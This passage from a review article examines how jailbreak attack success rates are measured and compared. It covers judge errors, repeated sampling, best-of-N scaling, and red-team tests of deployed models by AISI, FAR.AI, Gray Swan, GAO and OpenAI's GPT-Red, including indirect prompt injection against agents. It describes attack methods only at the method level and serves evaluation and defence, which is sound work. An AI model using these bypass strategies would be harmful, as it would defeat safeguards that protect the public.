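- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of conditions, such as the tester's access and resources.

The tester also needs a rule for turning several attempts at one request into a single success or failure. Together these define the attack success probability, $\alpha$.

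Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the underlying probabilities $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ would support the claim being made. A two-year survival rate for one drug and a three-year rate for another don't meet this condition, no matter how many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own $\alpha$. A real test replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with a list of requests and $s$ with a judge, and either substitution can introduce errors that a larger sample won't remove.

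A comparison can be unfair even when it uses one procedure throughout, because the judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. A fair comparison can also use different procedures, since tests in French and English need different requests but can still measure the same thing.

### One reply against 392

One of their examples of an invalid comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared GCG with their own method, Generation Exploitation, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that their method was more effective.

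Generation Exploitation samples eight replies under each of 49 generation settings, which makes 392 replies per request. A scoring model picks the reply that looks most harmful, and the judge rules on that one. For GCG, Huang and colleagues generated a single reply per request. The first rate therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 replies is harmful, and the second how often one reply is. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful reply each time would almost always count as a success under the first rule, since

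$$1 - 0.99^{392} = 0.98$$

A fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its run had worked.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 replies rose as the sampling became more random. This can happen because randomness spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose one request gets a harmful reply 40% of the time and another never does. The average is 20%, and after 49 tries of each, only the first will have succeeded. If the chances are 30% and 10%, the average is still 20%, but both requests will almost certainly succeed.

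Sending the same request repeatedly can therefore succeed about as often as using an elaborate method. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 methods by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times. They recorded at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point difference is uncertain.

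### Harmless "harmful" requests

The 160 requests also show how a list can misrepresent $\mathcal{D}$. Chu and colleagues wrote them to break the usage policies of large AI providers, but one only asks how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

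Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as surprising given OpenAI's explicit ban. But in many of those successes, the models may have been answering questions they were allowed to answer. Comparisons between topics have a related problem, because nobody has checked whether it is equally hard to get a model to answer the requests on each topic.

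### What judge errors do to a rate

For one reply per request, the expected success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail on half of requests, and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's replies. On model A the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so the recorded rate is 46%. On model B it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the recorded rate is 60%. Model B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

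In published results, changing the judge has reversed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the rates were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. If the model fails half the time, the recorded rate is 50%, which is correct. If it fails 2% of the time, the recorded rate is 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded failures are false. A judge that worked well on an older, less safe model can therefore overstate the failure rate of a safer one.

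Real judges differ widely in both kinds of error. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts with the majority votes of human raters on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the failures, and about 84% of the replies it flagged were real failures. Three general chat models acting as judges caught only 6% to 65% of the failures, though 81% to 94% of the replies they flagged were real failures.

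### Eight judges on identical replies

Researchers often choose a judge without defining what it should detect, so their definition of harm comes with whichever dataset or judge they picked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from six conference collections and libraries. Of these, 66 reported attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, 18 left the decision to an existing model, and 23 gave no definition (a few papers combined approaches).

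To measure how much this matters, Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same replies. They sent the 520 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once with suffixes from a low-compute run of GCG and once with a white-box method that changes the model's internal activations to suppress refusals. The judges were a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four different prompts for GPT-4o. The first author also labelled all 1,040 replies from the GCG test by hand and found 48 failures. The table shows the results for GCG.

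| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
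| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and they rejected 918 of those. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real failures. On Llama 3, the highest attack success rate from any judge was four times the lowest for the same text.

A rate can also be right by accident. When GPT-4o judged with a scale but no criteria, it missed 16 failures and raised 16 false alarms. These errors cancelled out, so its total matched the human total even though a third of its individual findings were wrong.

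### When the ranking changed

According to the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable to GCG, and six of the eight judges scored them within one percentage point of each other. Of the other two, the HarmBench classifier recorded more failures on Llama 2, while OpenAI's moderation tool recorded more than twice as many on Llama 3. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

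The two judges made different kinds of errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 failures, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or reviews. The moderation tool raised 34 false alarms on Llama 3, and the phrase list identified 32 of those replies as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool reads only the reply, so it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb. It also has no category for misinformation, which makes it a doubtful reward for Kov, since Moss's five requests included disinformation.

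Judges disagree partly because they define harm differently. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged the story as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o prompts treated it as parody. A judge can assess whether the model followed the request or whether the result could hurt someone, and these criteria give different results for an obvious joke. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On one five-point scale, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

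The method that changes activations still scored 58 to 91 points higher than GCG under every judge. The choice of judge is most likely to change a conclusion when the rates are close.

The experiment used only English requests from one dataset, two old open models and one language model as a judge. Its prompt for Llama Guard left out the official list of hazard categories. One person supplied all the human labels. Wan and colleagues treat these labels as a reference point, not as the truth, so the judge that agreed with the labels most may just have applied a standard of harm closest to that person's. The review covers only papers that describe their work as red teaming.

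### GASP under three judges

Basani and Zhang scored GASP's results separately with a list of refusal phrases, StrongREJECT (a published language-model judge) and GASPEval, the 21-question judge that guides GASP's search. On LLaMA-3-8B, the ASR@10 was 1%, 34% or 71%, depending on the scoring method.

The 1% is clearly too low. Basani and Zhang read the replies and found that many contained harmful content along with a warning, which the phrase list wrongly counted as a refusal. On the same model, two other methods scored 100% with the phrase list but between 48% and 62% with the other judges. Because the list's scores were far too low for one method and far too high for the others, they could not be used to rank the methods.

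It is harder to choose between 34% and 71%. Basani and Zhang argue that StrongREJECT misses subtly harmful replies, which would make the higher figure more accurate. But GASP's search may have learned to exploit GASPEval's mistakes, the same risk as in ASTPrompter's training. If GASPEval were better at spotting harm, it should have found more failures for other methods too. On this model, its rates for the other six methods were within eight points of StrongREJECT's, and sometimes lower. For GASP's first attempt, GASPEval recorded 6% and StrongREJECT 9%. The large gap appears only when GASP has ten attempts. This makes exploitation plausible, but proving it would take human labels on the disputed replies.

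*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected labels of this kind for five other methods. Human ratings of the replies' harmfulness hardly changed as the searches went on. In one comparison, the researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each method's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. A method that samples a very large number of replies had the highest rate before this correction and the lowest after it. However, people labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged, so the study provides little evidence about harmful replies that judges miss. Its finding that judges did barely better than a coin flip applies only to these flagged replies.

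### From one attempt to ten

If every request had the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the success rate over $k$ attempts would be

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

GASP's published rates for one attempt can be put into this formula and compared with its published rates for ten.

| Target | Judge | One attempt | Ten attempts, predicted | Ten attempts, reported |
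|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GASPEval | 11% | 69% | 68% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | 7% | 52% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | GASPEval | 6% | 46% | 71% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | StrongREJECT | 9% | 61% | 34% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GASPEval | 9% | 61% | 64% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | StrongREJECT | 15% | 80% | 31% |

With StrongREJECT, the reported rate is always well below the prediction. The most likely reason is that some requests are harder than others. Suppose that on LLaMA-3.1-8B, 34 of the 100 requests had a 21% chance of success on each attempt and the other 66 had none. The rate would be 7% for one attempt and 31% for ten, as reported. Further attempts would add almost nothing, because nearly all the vulnerable requests would already have succeeded. The rate can also fall short of the prediction if the ten suffixes are so similar that they tend to fail together, or if the later ones are weaker than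 the first.

With GASPEval, the reported rate is close to the prediction on two models. The requests may still have differed in difficulty, since departures from the prediction in opposite directions can cancel out. Real requests are also unlikely to be equally hard, and random mistakes by a judge would produce much the same pattern because they would fall fairly evenly on all requests.

On LLaMA-3-8B, ten equally good, independent attempts would each need a success rate of about 12% to reach 71% overall, twice the 6% recorded for the first attempt. Differences in difficulty between requests cannot explain this gap, because for a given average success rate they can only lower the rate over several attempts. The later suffixes may have worked better, although Basani and Zhang designed the generator to produce its best suffix first. Different suffixes may also have worked on different requests.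 The first attempt's 6% may be low by chance, since six successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Each figure is also the median of three runs, so the two rates may come from different runs.

The judge's false alarms also accumulate over attempts. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, a model that never fails will have an ASR@10 of about 40%.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

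Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single chance $p$ with a spread of chances across requests, which they model with a beta distribution. For a large number of attempts $N$, this gives

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)} N^{-a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the shape of the distribution and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The exponent $a$ controls how quickly the remaining requests give way. If $a$ is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of requests with no success to 40% of what it was.

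In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to the text did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the generator. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on whether they are compared by first-attempt success rate or by ASR@1000.

Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate for 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate directly gave an average error of 12 points. That simpler method assigns no chance of success to a request that had no successes in 100 attempts, when its true chance might be one in 500 per attempt.

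*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal on Vicuna-7B. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 replies, compared with 32% for a fixed fictional template with one reply. When both had at most five replies, the template's success rate was 66% and the rewriting method's was 16%. Lowering the limit also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not account for the whole difference.

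They also sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each. In their main test, with one reply per request, the success rate had been zero under all three judges. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% according to a list of refusal phrases, 80% according to a classifier and 50% according to a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent. Even so, the lower figures suggest that a model that refuses a request once may still comply if someone repeats it.

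### What to report with a rate

Both measurement studies and Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the details that a reader needs to interpret a rate. Taken together, these are:

- how the researchers chose the requests, and why answering each one would count as a failure;
- what counts as success, including the judge's version, instructions and cutoff;
- how often the judge misses failures and raises false alarms on a sample labelled by people, separately for each target model and method;
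- whether that judge also guided the search;
- how many replies each request received, how many further queries the search used and when it stopped;
- the target model's version, standing instructions and sampling settings;
- the success rate of the unaltered requests with the same number of replies and the same judge;
- the number of requests and complete runs, with a margin of error.

Researchers also need to state how they count successes, because "success over ten attempts" is ambiguous. ASR@10 normally counts a request as a success if at least one of ten attempts works, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if every attempt works, so its rate falls as the number of attempts grows. Like FlipJev's repeated queries, the stricter rule measures how reliably an attack works. Researchers who publish the result of every attempt let readers calculate both rates.

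GASP's 71% attack success rate against LLaMA-3-8B is based on 100 test requests written by an AI model. An attack on a request counted as successful if at least one of ten suffixes drew a reply that GASPEval, the judge used in the search, scored as harmful. The first suffix succeeded on six requests. With StrongREJECT as the judge, the success rate over ten attempts was 34%.

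## Tests of deployed models in 2025 and 2026

GASP's 71% came from an open model, so anyone can download the same copy and repeat the test. The public uses a closed model through a larger system that the developer runs and can change at any time. Testing that system measures the model together with the safeguards around it.

### What a deployed system adds

An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also lists banning people who misuse a model, paying outsiders to report weaknesses, and fixing those weaknesses quickly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) adds monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activations, which may reveal a harmful answer before it appears. Rate limits cap how many requests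 an account can send in a given time. Silent updates change the model, the filters or the standing instructions without changing the product's name.

If a filter returns the same notice for every blocked request, the search has no graded scores to guide it. An output filter can also hide a failure, because the model may write a harmful reply that the tester never sees. The result then applies only to that model with that filter, and the same model may behave differently in another product.

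Account monitoring limits how much testers can gain by repeating attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63% without bans, but the risk of a ban lowers it to about one in six, and planning more attempts would barely raise it. An automated black-box search by the AI Security Institute against deployed filters took hundreds of thousands of queries, which gives monitoring many chances to detect such a search. Testers who work with a developer may be exempt from bans, in which case their results don't account for this safeguard.

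A rate limit mainly slows the search. At 60 queries a minute, Kov's ten target queries would take ten seconds, but 600,000 queries would take a week. The longer it runs, the more likely the system is to change before the search ends. A tree search would then compare scores from two different systems, and a method like Kov, which stores and reuses replies, would not detect the change.

The biggest obstacle to repeating a result is that developers update models without announcing it. When a second tester can't reproduce a failure, the first may have been lucky, or the developer may have fixed the weakness since. The systems behind Kov's failure on GPT-4 and GASP's results on closed models may have changed in this way. Testing a dated snapshot of the model helps, but the developer can still change the filters in front of it.

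Safeguards also complicate comparisons between open and closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The company tested closed models through their developers' services, but ran open models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to represent a determined attacker, who can run an open model without classifiers, but it is less informative about a business that adds its own.

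Public tests of deployed systems mostly used people or fixed sets of prompts. The clearest exception is an automated tester that OpenAI trained. None of the testers attributes its main results to adversarial suffixes or Monte Carlo tree search, so these results are not evidence for or against those methods.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards in partnership with the largest AI companies. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of requests the model should refuse. By December 2025 they had found one for every system tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

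Some systems had become much harder to break. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

However, the 10 minutes covered only finding and applying a weakness that was already public, not the work of first discovering it. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new technique. Some of the 40-fold difference therefore reflects the lack of a ready-made attack on that system. Closing off public attacks is still an improvement, since most people who might misuse a model could not develop a new attack. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its expert did.

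Results from two systems on one subject can't establish a general trend, and the institute stresses that progress was uneven. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute's testers often found it much easier to get systems to comply with other kinds of harmful request. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available techniques. Open models were particularly hard to defend, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

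More capable models were not reliably safer. Using data from a public contest, the institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes robustness mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes this as the institute's first public overview of its kind.

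### FAR.AI's price comparison

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, asked in July 2026 how much it would cost an attacker to find a reusable technique for each of four leading models. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program drew 1,000 combinations of them at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. The combinations did not change in response to the model's replies.

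The team sent these through the developers' APIs, so the tests included whatever safeguards the developers ran there. The 360 requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Testing every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues used three rounds for each model and subject:

1. Try the combination on eight requests, and continue if it succeeds on at least half.
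2. Try it on 24 new requests, with the same threshold.
3. Try it on all 72 requests for that subject, and count it as universal if it succeeds on at least 75%.

The early rounds should eliminate few good candidates. A combination with a 75% success rate would pass the first round about 97% of the time.

The table gives the number of combinations that were universal in at least one subject. The costs are for random search. The figure for the two models that withstood the attacks comes from FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

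| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. If one in 300 random combinations had worked on Claude Fable 5, a sample of 1,000 would have included at least one about 96% of the time. Any working combinations in this collection must therefore be rare. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

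On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations proved universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert included techniques with a good record and left out weak ones, without searching against any particular model. Yoo and colleagues had likewise found, in a benchmark of word replacements, that the candidates available to a search can matter more than the search algorithm. But expert and random combinations succeeded on much the same subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates on Grok and Gemini. This suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

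Newer versions were not always better defended. Ten expert combinations were universal for biological threats on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal combinations as Grok 4.3, or more. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted everything in the collection.

### What FAR.AI's zeros leave open

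FAR.AI's judge made errors that would mostly lower the counts. The judge was a language model that scored each reply on three measures, and a reply had to pass all three to count as a success. Among 600 replies labelled by people, it counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. False positives at that rate could hardly raise an ineffective combination to the 75% threshold, but the misses could drop an effective one below it. The miss rate was highest in biology, at a third, which makes the apparent improvement between the two versions of Grok less certain.

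Errors of this size are unlikely to explain why none of 1,500 combinations worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues also ran the first round on these two models at a medium reasoning setting, where models are generally easier to break than at a high setting. The difference between the two pairs of models therefore looks real for this kind of test.

Timm and colleagues excluded every method that repeatedly queries a target and adapts to the result, such as GCG, because running such a search for each of thousands of tests would have cost too much. They note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where results from fixed prompts tend to plateau. The two zeros are therefore good evidence about common, ready-made techniques but very little about the sequential searches described in earlier sections.

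*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, argues that defences need adaptive tests, because a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who studies it and adjusts.

Timm and colleagues checked that the successful replies were specific and relevant, but did not test whether the information was accurate or how much it would help someone cause harm. They cite recent research suggesting that capable models lose little accuracy when someone bypasses their safeguards.

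### Rates per attempt from Gray Swan

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which people try to make models fail, then uses the attacks to build tests for other models. The company launched a public tracker of its results on 1 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, for three of the newest models on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as of 3 December.

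| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These attacks come from people, and some take several messages. The rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. If every chemical request were equally hard and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried each request ten times would succeed at least once on 13% of requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% of requests to Gemini 4 Neon. The real figures could be lower, because some requests are harder than others, or higher, if the attacker learns from each reply.

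The rates are also consistent with FAR.AI finding no universal technique for an earlier OpenAI model. A model can fail on a few per cent of attempts, each for a different reason, even if no single technique works on three quarters of requests. A reusable technique is much more useful than an occasional success to someone who needs many answers.

In a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and caused 157,308 model failures, a rate of 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) caused at least one failure. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that leads to one failure has a rate of 10%, even though the attack succeeded.

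An earlier contest, with the AI Security Institute, ran in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 failures in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) on 22 models. The models and tasks both changed between the contests, so the fall to 2.8% doesn't show that models became safer.

A third contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. Each model's failure rate is more informative than whether it failed at all, because the models faced an average of about 21,000 attacks each. At that number, a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still have had an 88% chance of failing at least once.

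Contests can find failures that a program would miss, but they need a steady supply of motivated people. Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies, using both single messages and conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. These ranges do not show how much any particular model's rate rose, because the lowest rates in the two tests may come from different models, as may the highest. Cisco concludes that a single-message rate does not reliably predict what happens when an attacker can adapt.

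### Covert tests of four popular products

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public issues for Congress, covertly tested widely used AI platforms and described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the GAO tested the four most popular platforms in the spring of 2026, and each took less than 12 hours to produce an attack plan that the GAO judged feasible.

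The GAO randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios and reported the results under letters instead of names. The test showed that all four platforms could fail, but it doesn't support ranking them, because each faced only one scenario and they did not all face the same one.

Claude failed the GAO's test but withstood FAR.AI's. The GAO needed to obtain only one plan, while FAR.AI required one technique to work on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. FAR.AI also tested in late June and July, and the model or its safeguards may have changed since the spring.

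### GPT-Red

OpenAI built GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its models before release and to supply training examples for fixing them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that people can find new kinds of failure but cannot produce enough varied examples to train a model on. GPT-Red concentrates on prompt injection. It sends the target model an input, revises the input based on the response, and tries again.

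GPT-Red tests models sequentially, but OpenAI describes neither a suffix search nor a tree search. As with ASTPrompter and DialTree, most of the effort goes into training a language model to write good inputs. The main difference is that GPT-Red's targets train at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defending models earn one for resisting while completing their original tasks. Once the defenders learn to resist a trick, it stops earning rewards, so GPT-Red can't keep using it as it could against a fixed model.

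Defenders also need the model to complete its task. A model that ignored all the material it reads would resist every injection but fail at the task.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the human testers in 13%. OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side made per scenario, so part of the gap could come from GPT-Red having more tries. On ten new tests of a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded more often and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 did when instructed to play the same role, which is some evidence that GPT-Red's special training helped.

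GPT-Red also transferred an attack from a simulation to a real system. OpenAI had it develop the attack on a simulated version of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The attack then achieved all three goals on the live agent. The simulation served much the same purpose as a surrogate model, but it closely copied the real system, which makes transfer easier than it was between Vicuna and GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards in July 2026.

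OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed one sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

The 0.05% success rate comes from scenarios that OpenAI held back from training, but the attacks come from GPT-Red, which also helped to train the model. An independent tester might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never looks for. The choice of attack also matters. One class of direct injection, discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that this class succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement, but the rate could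 still be far above 0.05%.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that outsiders cannot misuse abilities the company deliberately trained into it. As a result, they also cannot repeat the comparison with human testers or try GPT-Red on another company's models. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red.

### Disclosure and repeat tests

Testers of deployed models have good reason to withhold details that other researchers would need to check their work. FAR.AI published its procedure, test dates, model versions and error rates, but removed information about the techniques that worked. It sent the full report to the developers before publication and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers. The AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and does not name the two systems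 in its comparison of expert effort.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. But its *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* reports that the company shared data from the prompt-injection contest with the UK and US institutes and the participating developers, and released an evaluation kit for anyone to use. Sharing helps developers fix weaknesses. It could also make a model look more robust in later tests with similar attacks than it would be against new ones.

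Developers have to decide which reported bypasses to deal with first. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate the severity of each bypass. The rating is based on how much capability the bypass gives an attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use. An attack success rate measures none of these directly. A technique that works on 5% of requests could be more serious than one that works on 50%, if the 5% includes the most dangerous requests.

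Fixing a weakness makes the original result harder to check. FAR.AI adapted its building blocks instead of copying public prompts because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. Developers now have FAR.AI's own combinations and can block those too. If a researcher with the full report reran the tests on Grok 4.5 and found fewer than 63 universal combinations, the researcher could not tell from the count alone whether the developer had improved its safeguards or the first test had been wrong. The researcher would also need a record of the developer's changes or access to the system as it was in July 2026.
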